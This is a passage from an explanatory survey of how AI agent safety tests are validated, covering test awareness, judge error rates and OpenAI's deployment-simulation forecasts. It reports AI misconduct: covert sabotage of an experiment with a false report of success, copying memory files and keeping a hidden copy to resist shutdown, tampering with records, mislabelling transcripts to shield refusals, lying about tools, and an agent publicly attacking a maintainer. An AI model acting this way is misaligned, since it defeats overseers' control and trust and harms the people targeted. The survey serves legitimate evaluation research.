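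Even the refined audits are far from convincing. Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran models inside real coding assistants, such as Claude Code, and had the auditor simulate only what was outside them. Combining this with the refinement method gave the highest win rates in coding scenarios, but the rate for GPT-5.5 was only 9%. They then started audits from the first message of 50 real coding sessions, so that the tasks were as ordinary as the originals. On Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither method alone reached a 20% win rate. These results are much worse than Souly and colleagues' near-chance result with earlier models. Newer models may be better at spotting fakes, but the two teams also built their imitations differently.

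### OpenAI's measurements on GPT-5.2

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports the largest comparison of tests with real use. To create what they call a simulated deployment, OpenAI's researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the final response and had GPT-5.2 write a new one. They gave full transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was ordinary traffic or a test. A second monitor looked for explicit statements in the model's reasoning that it was in an alignment test, and a third looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how it was being overseen.

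| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Model stated that it was in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

The copy also recognised 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from four tests of coding and question-answering ability. Judging by its reasoning, it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests seem to have come from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

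The table also shows that when a model doesn't mention being tested, this is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. GPT-5.2 identified all the reward-hacking transcripts as tests when asked, but its output mentioned this unprompted in about one in eighty.

Simulated traffic closely matches real traffic partly because everything before the last response in a simulated conversation is real. The match is good evidence that regenerating one response doesn't add clues that the conversation is a test. It provides little evidence about scenarios that a tester writes from scratch, with an invented user, task and tool responses. A simulation that looks real can also produce an inaccurate forecast. The figures cover only ChatGPT conversations, so the same researchers' comparison of real and simulated coding sessions is a better guide for long agent tasks.

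### The dispute over staged scenarios

If models recognise most written scenarios as tests, it is fair to ask how much we can learn from the alarming ones. Sceptics say a staged scenario shows only what a determined tester can provoke. Others reply that real deployments are full of strange and conflicting set-ups, so a strange scenario can still be relevant. Lynch and colleagues' case studies provide evidence for both views.

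In one simulated test, Gemini 3.1 Pro works as a research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. It objects to an experiment on another model, but the project lead overrules it and restricts its posting rights. The experiment is due to start that night. Gemini puts a file full of zeros where the training program will load it, so that the experiment has no effect, and then reports that everything went well. It admits what it did only when the lead asks pointed questions. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, covertly in 11 of them. One other model interfered covertly once, and the remaining ten never did so in 200 runs.

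Lynch and colleagues say that they searched for dramatic failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody had tuned the scenario to it. Twenty runs per model is also a small sample. Gemini sabotaged covertly in 11 of its 20 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 34% to 74%, and a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. In 12 of its runs, Gemini said that it might be in a test. It sabotaged covertly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to settle whether suspicion played a part.

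Ahlqvist and colleagues add to the sceptics' case. On three models, they gave the auditor about eight times as many turns and let it try several lines of attack in each audit. The most concerning line of attack in each audit produced worse behaviour than their refined audits typically found, but was much less realistic. Researchers who publish their most alarming transcript may therefore be publishing one of their least believable. Google DeepMind researchers report that it is very hard to get models to do something concerning without some drama in the scenario. Their best examples started from surprising behaviour in real use, and even those mostly had innocent explanations, such as ambiguous instructions.

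Real use also contains plenty of situations that look contrived. Some people leave coding agents running unattended overnight in a loop that repeats the same instruction until the work is finished. Others fill their instructions with warnings in capital letters. Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4.6 used an internal tool in an unsupported way by setting a variable whose name warned that anyone who misused it would be fired. A reviewer who saw that variable in a simulated test might well have marked it as unrealistic.

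Some of the case studies are also less dramatic than the sabotage one. In one, the founder of a failing company asks an agent to tidy up its records, which includes removing a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. People have long hidden payments from investors, so an agent could plausibly receive this request.

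The most persuasive case study concerns automatic judges. Lynch and colleagues showed models 18 transcripts in which Claude had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether Claude had complied. The right answer was always no. When the prompt said that "non-compliant" transcripts would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the prompt instead said that "compliant" transcripts would be the ones to discourage, the figure fell to 16.7%. Companies do use models to label training data, and only the stated consequence changed between the prompts, so the comparison doesn't depend on a dramatic scenario. However, the researchers chose subjects that Claude models care about, and GPT-5.5 was wrong only 11.1% of the time under the first prompt. Some of the judges also suspected a trick. Anyone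 who uses a model to flag failures should at least avoid telling it what will happen to the agents it flags.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes staged scenarios as stress tests that don't represent ordinary interactions, but also as early warnings that policymakers shouldn't dismiss.

### An incident outside any test

Lynch and colleagues point to a real case as a warning sign. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad permissions on a user's behalf. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, the agent researched Shambaugh and published a personal attack accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping". It later apologised, according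 to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*.

The incident is strong evidence that an agent can retaliate against a person who blocks its work even when no safety researcher has set up the situation. Reviewers could reasonably have called the same transcript far-fetched if it had come from a simulated test. That objection is hard to make here because the incident involved a real name, a real project and a public blog post.

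The incident is much weaker evidence of how often such things happen, because nobody has published a count of the agents that had code rejected and moved on. The database's record doesn't identify the underlying model, so testers can't check whether that model would have behaved the same way in a simulation. According to Shambaugh's own account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment. So the set-up was partly staged too, though by the agent's owner, and Shambaugh hadn't agreed to take part.

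Lynch and colleagues also wrote a scenario inspired by the incident, in which an operator tells an OpenClaw agent to close its contributions and shut down. Gemini first copied its memory files to a public blog. When the operator objected, it removed the visible request for help but kept a secret copy elsewhere. This is alarming, but it doesn't reproduce what happened to Shambaugh, because the agent resisted a shutdown and didn't attack anyone. A closer check would put several known models in the original situation, with a rejected contribution and a named maintainer, and count how many write a post attacking the maintainer.

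## What can be calculated from a validity rate

A validity rate describes only runs that a judge has already flagged, but because it is a percentage, readers easily mistake it for a measure of how often an agent fails. To calculate a failure rate from it, a tester also needs the total number of runs, the number of failures the judge missed, and some idea of how often the tested situation comes up in real use. The matplotlib incident doesn't provide a failure rate either. It proved that an agent can retaliate against a person in real use, but nobody can say how often this happens.

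### One test, several rates

Suppose a tester puts an agent through 1,000 simulated runs. The automatic judge flags 240 of them as failures, and reviewers read all 240 and confirm 165. The judge also passes 50 runs that are real failures. Assume for now that the reviewers are always right and that someone has found those 50.

| | Real failure | Not a real failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged the run | 165 | 75 | 240 |
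| Judge passed the run | 50 | 710 | 760 |
| Total | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

Every rate that people quote from such a test divides one of these numbers by another.

| Rate | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the test | flagged runs / all runs | 240 / 1,000 = 24.0% |
| Validity rate | confirmed failures / flagged runs reviewed | 165 / 240 = 68.8% |
| Recall | confirmed failures / all real failures | 165 / 215 = 76.7% |
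| False positive rate | false alarms / all runs that were not real failures | 75 / 785 = 9.6% |
| True failure rate in the test | all real failures / all runs | 215 / 1,000 = 21.5% |

The failure rate in the test is close to the true rate only because the 75 false alarms and 50 missed failures nearly cancel out, which might not happen with a different judge.

The validity rate comes from 240 reviews, so its 95% interval is about 63% to 75%. This assumes the runs are independent. If the 1,000 runs were ten repeats of 100 scenarios, one badly simulated payment tool could cause ten false alarms, and the real uncertainty would be larger. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated eight equally good systems on tasks that came in related groups of ten. Ignoring the groups produced at least one false difference between systems 18.8% of the time,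 compared with 3.5% when the analysis allowed for them.

The interval is also reliable only if the tester decided in advance how many runs to review. A team that recalculates it after every review and stops when the answer looks clear will be overconfident. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after each of up to 3,000 runs, all the intervals contained the true value in only 53.5% of simulations.

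### Why ToolEmu's false positive rate is not 31%

A validity rate of 68.8% means that 31.2% of flagged runs were false alarms. Statisticians call this share the false discovery rate. The false positive rate is the 75 false alarms divided by the 785 runs that were not real failures, or 9.6%.

The survey by Li and colleagues gives 31.2% as ToolEmu's false positive rate twice, once as a drawback that comes with ToolEmu's speed and once to describe tests with model-imitated tools in general. A reader would reasonably conclude that such tests wrongly flag almost a third of safe behaviour. In the invented example, the rate would be that high only if 595 of the 760 runs that the judge passed had really been failures. If the judge had missed no failures, the rate would be 9.0%.

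The survey also reports that ToolEmu's safest agent failed 23.9% of the time, which makes 31.2% an unlikely false positive rate. If 23.9% is the share of that agent's runs that the judge flagged, a judge that flagged 31.2% of safe runs must have flagged real failures less often than safe runs. The survey doesn't say how many runs were safe or how many failures the judge missed, so ToolEmu's actual false positive rate can't be calculated from it.

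### Estimating the failures that the judge missed

In practice, the number of missed failures, 50 here, is the hardest figure to get. If nobody reads the 760 passed runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 16.5%, if the judge missed no failures, to 92.5%, if every passed run was a failure.

Reading a random sample of the passed runs narrows this range quickly. Suppose reviewers read one passed run in five, or 152 runs, and find 10 failures. That gives an estimate of 50 missed failures, with a 95% interval of about 28 to 89. If the validity review was right, recall is between about 65% and 86%, and the true failure rate is between about 19% and 25%. Reviewers have read 392 runs in total instead of 1,000.

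The sample has to be random, with a known chance of selection for every run. If reviewers never looked at very long runs, for example, and those made up a fifth of the total, the failure rate among them could be anything, so the overall rate would have a range 20 points wide. In a similar example, Ameur and colleagues could only place an agent's success rate between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true value was 52.5%. Extrapolating from the short runs gave 43.1%, which was below that range.

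The 21.5% also depends on how the tester counts the 75 rejected runs. If reviewers rejected a run because the simulated bank behaved strangely, the run doesn't show what the agent would have done with a real bank, so counting it as safe could be wrong. The agent might have paid the right person or made a different mistake.

### From the test to real use

The deployment rate depends on exposure, which is how often the tested situation arises:

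deployment rate = exposure × true failure rate in that situation

In a service with a million sessions a day, a true failure rate of 21.5% means about 22 failures a day if the situation arises in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, and about 2,150 if it arises in 1 of every 100. The validity rate is 68.8% in both cases, and the other numbers in the two tables are also the same, because the test hasn't changed.

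Better reviewing can't make up for not knowing the exposure. In the example, the sampling error in the missed failures changes the result by a factor of about 1.3, while the two guesses about exposure differ by a factor of 100.

Most tests contain many scenarios, and each needs its own exposure. Suppose half of the 1,000 runs used a scenario with two payees called Miller, in which the agent failed 40% of the time, and the other half used a routine payment, in which it failed 3% of the time. The average is still 21.5%, and the Miller scenario accounts for 200 of the 215 failures (93%). If the Miller situation arises in 1 of 10,000 sessions and the routine payment in 1 of 20, then in 100,000 sessions the agent would fail about 4 times in the Miller scenario and about 150 times on routine payments. The Miller scenario would therefore account for less than 3% of these failures in use.

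A tester can sometimes estimate exposure from records, for example by counting how many customers have two payees with the same surname. Tests that start from a random sample of real sessions, as OpenAI's simulated deployments do, already reflect exposure. A scenario that someone wrote because it seemed worrying gives no estimate of exposure.

### Why the rate doesn't carry over

The validity rate depends on how often the agent really fails, as well as on how good the judge is:

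validity rate = (recall × true failure rate) / (recall × true failure rate + false positive rate × (1 − true failure rate))

The validity rate varies greatly between agents for the judge from the example, which has a recall of 76.7% and a false positive rate of 9.6%.

| True failure rate of the agent | Validity rate with the same judge |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
| 21.5% | 69% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 1% | 8% |

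If a company made its agent much safer, the validity rate of its test would fall sharply. Reviewers might conclude that the test had got worse, even though the judge still wrongly flagged the same proportion of safe runs and there were fewer real failures to find.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* also shows that a smaller share of a judge's warnings are correct when faults are rare. If 1% of an agent's runs contained a fault, 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. At 5%, 63% would be. The study's collection had 416 faulty runs and 193 correct ones. Gemma 3 27B, one of the two best judges, caught 85% of the faults and wrongly flagged 3% of the correct runs, so about 98% of its warnings in that collection would have been correct.

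Changing the judge also changes the validity rate. In the same study, gpt-oss 120B caught 96% of the faults and wrongly flagged 14% of the correct runs, while the smaller gpt-oss 20B caught 71% and wrongly flagged 1%. If 5% of runs were faulty, about 27% of the larger model's flags would be correct, compared with about 79% of the smaller model's, but the smaller model would miss 29% of the faults.

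The validity rate depends on the scenarios tested because some failures are easier to confirm than others. Jones and colleagues' rates were 89% for severe harms and 69% for mild ones. At those rates, a test that found nine severe failures for every mild one would have a validity rate of 87%, and a test with the opposite mix would have a rate of 71%, even with the same agent, judge and reviewers.

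All these calculations treat the judge's recall and false positive rate as fixed, which is optimistic because different agents produce different trajectories for the judge to read. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis, which they did not rerun, of three judges that assessed web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs as successes among the shortest third of trajectories, but 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that takes more steps would therefore get more false alarms without performing any worse. The difference may not be due to length itself, since long runs may also be harder tasks.

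Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't reliably improve accuracy. With three independent attempts, a majority vote would raise accuracy from 70% to 78% on kinds of run the judge usually gets right, but lower it from 30% to 22% on kinds it usually gets wrong.

Judges may also make the same mistakes as the agents they assess. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on general benchmarks and found that each judge inflated the scores of models weaker than itself, especially models from the same company. This happens because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. In a safety test, such a judge would miss failures that another company's model might catch. The paper recommends checking every pairing of model and judge against correct labels.

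In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) similarly advise organisations that run several agents together to recalibrate the judge against people whenever the tasks, the underlying model or the judge changes. They also point out that rewording an agent's prompt or giving it a new tool effectively creates a different agent.

### How a comparison can reverse

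Suppose the tester runs a second agent through the same 1,000 scenarios.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the judge flagged | 240 | 200 |
| Confirmed failures | 165 | 190 |
| Validity rate | 69% | 95% |
| Missed failures | 50 | 60 |
| True failure rate | 21.5% | 25.0% |

Agent B is more dangerous than agent A, but it looks safer when the tester compares the number of flagged runs. This is because the judge raises more false alarms about A, perhaps because A writes long explanations that sound like excuses.

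Correcting both agents with A's error rates makes matters worse. There is a standard formula for turning a flagged rate into a true rate:

true failure rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that act as judges. For agent A, the formula gives the correct failure rate of 21.5%. If the tester reuses A's recall and false positive rate for agent B, it gives 15.5% instead of the correct 25.0%. This increases B's apparent lead from 4 points to 6, even though B fails more often than A.

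The size of this error depends on the difference in the judge's accuracy between the two agents, divided by Youden's J, which is the judge's recall minus its false positive rate. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe runs as often as real failures. In the example, J is 0.67. If it were 0.3, the same difference in accuracy would make the estimate for B off by about 21 points instead of 9.5.

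*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data. It compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, made it look 12.7 points less accurate. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened the false gap to 33.0 points, and the 95% interval lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge was close to guessing on Gemma's answers.

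Using separate human labels for each model restored the correct order, but the best such method still put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, about three times its true size. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and drawing a weaker conclusion when J is low or clearly differs between them. This check can miss errors. On mathematics questions, where the models were almost tied, the judge's J did not clearly differ between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

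Fiedler's models answered exam questions, so the study doesn't show how often safety comparisons reverse. Ameur and colleagues' experiment is closer to agent testing, although its data are partly invented. They simulated four agents and corrected the judge's verdicts with one set of error rates for all four. In 250 repetitions, this method never ranked the agents correctly, and its estimate for one agent was off by 24.5 points on average. When people instead labelled a random sample of each agent's own runs, the average error stayed below 0.3 points for every agent.

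Some rankings are less sensitive to judge errors. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests models' safety across countries, flipped its judge's labels at random 1,000 times, at rates based on observed disagreement, and the order of the models barely changed. Random mistakes affect every model in much the same way, so they mostly make the differences between models harder to see. The mistakes that reverse a ranking fall more heavily on one model than another, and according to the paper, its simulations don't rule those out.

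### Correcting the simulation with paired real runs

To correct for the simulator's errors as well as the judge's, the tester has to run some of the same scenarios with real tools, or with a staging copy where a failure does no harm, and compare each pair of results.

Suppose 24% of the 1,000 simulated runs fail. The tester picks 50 scenarios at random and runs each one both ways, with accurate labels for both. Twelve of the simulated runs fail (24%) and eight of the real ones (16%). The real rate is 8 points lower, so the tester moves the overall figure by the same amount:

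estimate = 24% + (16% − 24%) = 16%

Here the result equals the real failure rate in the 50 pairs, but the simulation is useful when the 50 scenarios are unusual. If 15 of the simulated runs had failed (30%), the tester would know that the sample was harder than average, and the estimate would be 24% + (16% − 30%) = 10%.

The interval around the estimate depends on whether the same scenarios failed both ways.

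| Real failures that also failed in simulation | 95% interval around the 16% estimate |
|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 8% to 24% |
| 5 of 8 | 4% to 28% |
| 2 of 8 | 0% to 32% |
| No simulation, 50 real runs only | 6% to 26% |

Two of eight is about what chance would produce. With these numbers, the simulation narrows the interval only if at least seven of the eight real failures also failed in simulation. With fewer, it widens the interval. Fiedler's preferred method for judges avoids some of this widening by giving the proxy measurement less weight when it predicts the real one badly.

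*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a real robot arm, using a method called SureSim. The arm had to pick up objects and put them down in the right place, and a simulator imitated the arm, the table and the objects. The researchers scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a good grasp. In each experiment they combined 60 paired trials with hundreds or thousands of further simulations.

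For a control program trained only to pick up a tomato and tested on many other objects, simulated and real scores had a correlation of about 0.7. Combining the two shrank the interval for the average score by 14.4%, and a tester using real trials alone would have needed over 25% more of them to get an interval that narrow. For a more general program, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was over 20%. Running thousands of extra simulations soon stopped helping, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs of simulated and real scores.

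In one experiment, none of the SureSim methods beat real trials alone. The researchers dropped the hardest of the object's four starting positions, and the general program then had an almost perfect average score of 0.983 in the real world. The simulator still gave a plausible average of 0.932, but its scores for individual trials had almost no correlation with the real ones (−0.05). As in the table above, simulation helps only if the gap between paired simulated and real scores varies less than the real scores do, and here it varied about twice as much.

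This is worrying for safety tests, because a well-behaved agent resembles the robot that nearly always succeeded. If an agent fails in 1 of 1,000 real runs of a scenario, there is a 95% chance that 50 real runs will contain no failures, and we can then learn little from the pairs except that the rate is low. The method suits failures that are common once the situation arises.

The pairs should also be chosen at random, because a tester who runs only the easy scenarios with real tools will correct the hard ones by the wrong amount. Even without a formal correction, readers need to know whether anyone compared simulated results with real ones. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026), a review of AI agents that write programs for robots, lists the link between simulation and reality among five things that current studies rarely report.

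### Safety factors

When paired runs are impossible, a tester can multiply the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor that allows for the simulation's faults. Reid and colleagues write this as p × n. They recommend a small n for a well-checked simulation of a simple setting and a larger one for a complex setting, but don't say how large.

Parts of n can come from measurements. If a tester counts only the 165 confirmed failures, the rate is 16.5%. Adding the failures that the judge missed brings the count to 215, which is a factor of 1.3. Paired runs can supply another part. If 24% of runs fail in simulation and the real rate might be as high as 28%, a factor of about 1.2 covers the upper end. The rest of n is a guess about things nobody has measured, such as whether the agent behaved better because it recognised the test. A tester who reports n should separate the measured part from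 the guess, since a reader may accept one and not the other.

It makes more sense to apply the factor of 5 after weighting by exposure, which raises 2.15 failures per 100,000 sessions to about 11. Multiplying 24% by 5 directly would give 120%, which is impossible.

Multiplying a rate of zero by a safety factor also gives zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate in the blackmail scenario was 0%, but it rose to 7% when researchers suppressed the model's test awareness. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the true rate in the test could still be as high as about 0.3%, so it is better to multiply that upper limit than zero. Reid and colleagues prefer to look for rare failures by deliberately disturbing the simulation, with broken tools or a malfunctioning agent, rather than repeating it under normal conditions.

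Applying the same factor to agents A and B also cannot correct a comparison between them. If B looks safer before both results are adjusted by a factor of 3, it still looks safer afterward. Two different factors could reverse the order, but choosing them would require the separate reviews of A and B that the tester was trying to avoid.

Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simulation to a sandbox, then to a small pilot with extra supervision, and finally to full use with monitoring, and investigating any disagreement between stages before going on. At each stage, the tester can replace part of the guess in n with a measurement. But the pilot has to be large enough. If the forecast is 11 failures per 100,000 sessions, a pilot of 10,000 sessions would contain about one, so seeing none would be only slightly reassuring.

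## Forecasts checked against real use

Reviewers who confirm a simulated failure are giving an opinion about what could happen. Researchers can also forecast how often a model will misbehave and then count how often it does after release. OpenAI has done this on a large scale with ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Much less evidence of this kind exists for agents, and some of it comes from tests in which agents affected real people and organisations.

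### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI built its simulated deployments, which a model could barely tell from real traffic, mainly to make forecasts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent real conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
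3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have an automatic grader label every reply for each tracked kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast. Fix the grader's instructions and the forecast before looking at any results from real use.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

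If the grader flags 20 of 200,000 simulated replies, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. The random sample already reflects exposure, so the forecast needs no separate estimate of it.

Deployment simulation generates only one reply per conversation. In the permit-office run, the agent wrote a misleading note and closed the file a turn later. The method could catch the second step only if a real conversation had already reached that point. The researchers tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement, but that result offers little reassurance to people who run agents on long tasks.

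The main study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

GPT-5 graded both the simulated and the real replies, so the comparison can't reveal its grading mistakes. If it missed half of all invented facts in both sets, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly while the true rate was twice as high. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier safety reports, and the forecasts rely on that work without validating the graders further.

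The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. This was after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results, so nobody could have adjusted the new forecasts to fit them.

### Whether misbehaviour became more or less common

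A company deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which problems will get worse. To find out, OpenAI normally uses difficult prompts taken from real use that led earlier models to misbehave. The researchers compared this method with deployment simulation on nine kinds of disallowed content across the three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

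The difference comes from five cases, three of which concern extremist content. With the difficult prompts, the measured rate of extremist content stayed at 0.0% across all three releases, and the researchers counted each result of no change as a wrong prediction. In real use the rate rose, fell and rose again, and the simulation predicted all three changes correctly. Without the extremism cases, simulation still looks better, with 9 out of 10 correct against 7 out of 10 for the difficult prompts, but its lead is much smaller than 92% against 54%.

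Simulation's lead over the difficult prompts is also smaller when the comparison includes minor changes. Over all 27 combinations of release and content type, simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times. For the full set of tracked misbehaviours, including dishonesty, simulation was right in 84% of the cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

### How close the forecast rates were

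OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. For a misbehaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The table shows some of the better and worse forecasts for GPT-5.4 as rates per 100,000 replies.

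| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, lying about tools became three times as common, and the forecast was within 5% of the real rate. Anyone relying on GPT-5.2's record would have had no warning of the increase.

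The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 17 cases per million replies, but the actual rate was about 350, roughly 21 times as high. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a figure only about three times too low.

That assumption is hard for any forecast to beat, and overall the simulation didn't. The simulation came closer on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). The score measures how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were right, so common misbehaviours affect it most. The simulation's gain on lying about tools and its loss on invented facts nearly cancel out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

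Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's forecast was closer than the no-change assumption for 8 of 11 kinds of misbehaviour, which shows that the simulation can detect real changes. Where rates changed less, it was closer for only 3 of 9. Nobody knows before release which rates will change, and the first group includes only cases where the no-change assumption was off by a factor of at least 1.5.

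The researchers also found two errors. They had underestimated how well the difficult prompts could predict rates, and they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Both errors favoured the simulation. After the corrections, the simulation still predicted rates better than the difficult prompts did for 6 of 9 kinds of content (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results. With the original forecasts, made before the release, the p-value was 0.13.

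Much greater precision may also be unrealistic, because the rates are unstable. For a typical misbehaviour, the weekly rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed from that model to the next. OpenAI sometimes updated a model's standing instructions while it was in use, which may explain part of the variation.

### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use, or because people ask the new model for different things than they asked the old one. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4, after its release, reply in the simulation to messages from its own users. The following rates are invented to illustrate the method.

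| Replies that the grader read | Flagged per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in real use | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 in simulation, replying to GPT-5.4's users | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 in simulation, replying to GPT-5.2's users (the forecast) | 8 |

The top two rows use the same model and kind of traffic, so the factor of 2 between them comes from the simulated environment. The bottom two rows use the same model and environment, so the factor of 1.25 between them comes from the change in traffic. Together, these differences make the forecast 2.5 times too low. Such errors can also offset each other. For example, if the bottom figure were 20, the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

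In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software than the one that serves ChatGPT users, a mismatch they have since fixed.

This finding is encouraging for chat but less so for agents. The researchers can fix a mismatch in their own software, but tools that read and change outside data are harder to imitate, and agents use such tools constantly. OpenAI's coding-session experiment suggests that a well-equipped tool simulator can overcome much of this difficulty, but it includes no forecast checked against real use. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but they don't report GPT-5.5's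 rates after release.

Changes in traffic could also become a bigger problem than they were in this study. The GPT-5 models were fairly similar, and people's requests may change much more when a model gains a new ability. For example, people who learn that an assistant can pay their rent will start asking it to. Sampling more conversations from before that point would not turn up any such requests.

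### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't sample OpenAI's private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. The researchers had each new model write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations and compared the graded results with rates from real use.

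Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years out of date, but the forecasts are more useful for judging whether a problem is common or rare than for choosing between two similar models.

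*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Calculator hacking by GPT-5.1 also appeared in WildChat at roughly its real rate, although nobody had written those old conversations to provoke it.

The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour that matter most for agents, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the other kinds. That ratio is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all eight misalignment categories, since six of the eight are on the agent list, though they may have averaged the errors in different ways. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but a gap is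 easy to explain because two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages and few involve tools.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When the grader worked without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, because a grader can hardly tell that a model hid its doubts without seeing them.

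Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that also appeared in a published ranking based on Petri audits, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). The match is surprising because Petri's scenarios are about dramatic misconduct, while WildChat consists mostly of short everyday chats. Both methods may measure a general tendency to behave well. But Petri's overall scores may also depend largely on ordinary faults, such as making things up, which would make them a weaker measure of dramatic misconduct than they seem.

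OpenAI has no access to other companies' traffic, so neither ranking was checked against real use. The judge may also favour models from its own company. Replacing it with another model barely changed the order, but the replacement was also from OpenAI.

### Extrapolating to rare behaviours

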